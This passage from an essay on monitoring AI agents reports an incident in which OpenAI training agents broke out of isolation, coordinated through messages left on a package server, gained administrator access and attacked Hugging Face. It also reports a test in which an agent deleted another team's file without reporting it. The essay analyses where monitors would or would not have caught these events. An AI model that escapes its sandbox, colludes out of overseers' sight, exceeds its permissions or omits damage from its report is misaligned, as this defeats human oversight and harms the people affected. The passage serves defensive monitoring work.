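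Tests of detectors have the same limitation. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests prompt-injection detectors on deliberately difficult material, warns that its rates do not estimate false alarms in everyday use. User reports don't provide everyday rates either, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs occurred alongside the 3,607 incidents in *Reward Hacking in the Wild*.

### Whether an alarm would have come in time

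The best-documented recent incident involved agents that OpenAI was training. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but in July 2026 some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the agents had no Microsoft controls and were not doing office work, the dates show how much warning a monitor might get. The timeline below comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI. The signals in the last column are inferences from the events.

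| Date in 2026 | What happened | Signal that should have existed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task attacks an internal package server, fails, and discovers that it can save files there | Failed attempts to reach something off limits |
| Following days | Agents begin leaving messages for one another on the server | Many agents writing files unrelated to their tasks |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet indirectly | The server contacting unfamiliar sites |
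| 26 June | Agents exploit an unknown flaw and gain administrator access | New use of an administrator's token |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the server, and OpenAI revokes the stolen credentials | An outage |

The first signal came 18 days before agents reached the internet and 57 days before the outage. A detection system that took two days to report would still have left 16 days to act before agents reached the internet. Failed attempts to reach unauthorised resources are among the signs that Entra looks for in agents, so existing products could detect this kind of evidence.

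It is less certain that anybody would have acted on it. One failed attack by one agent in a large training run might well have looked like noise, and stopping the whole run would have been expensive. Removing the agents' ability to save files on the server would have been much cheaper. If doing so unnecessarily cost €500 and doing so when needed prevented a loss of €500,000, the rule for acting would justify it even if the chance that it was needed were only 0.1 per cent.

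A score for each agent would have had more trouble with what followed. Faisal puts the total at roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, or about 60 messages each. Each agent could have looked only slightly odd while the group was plainly doing something nobody had approved. When the package server fetched a web page for an agent, the connection would have appeared under the server's name, so it might not have raised any agent's score. A monitor would have needed to compare agents and connect the server's traffic to the agents that caused it. OpenAI's response includes prevention as well as monitoring. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

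Other failures give no warning. In one of Gray Swan's test scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting files was the agent's job, so probably nothing would have raised its risk score beforehand, and a single action did the damage. A response triggered by that deletion would have come too late to save the file, although it might have saved the next one. The company would have needed a check before the deletion to protect the first file, such as a rule that an agent can't delete a file another team has used that week.
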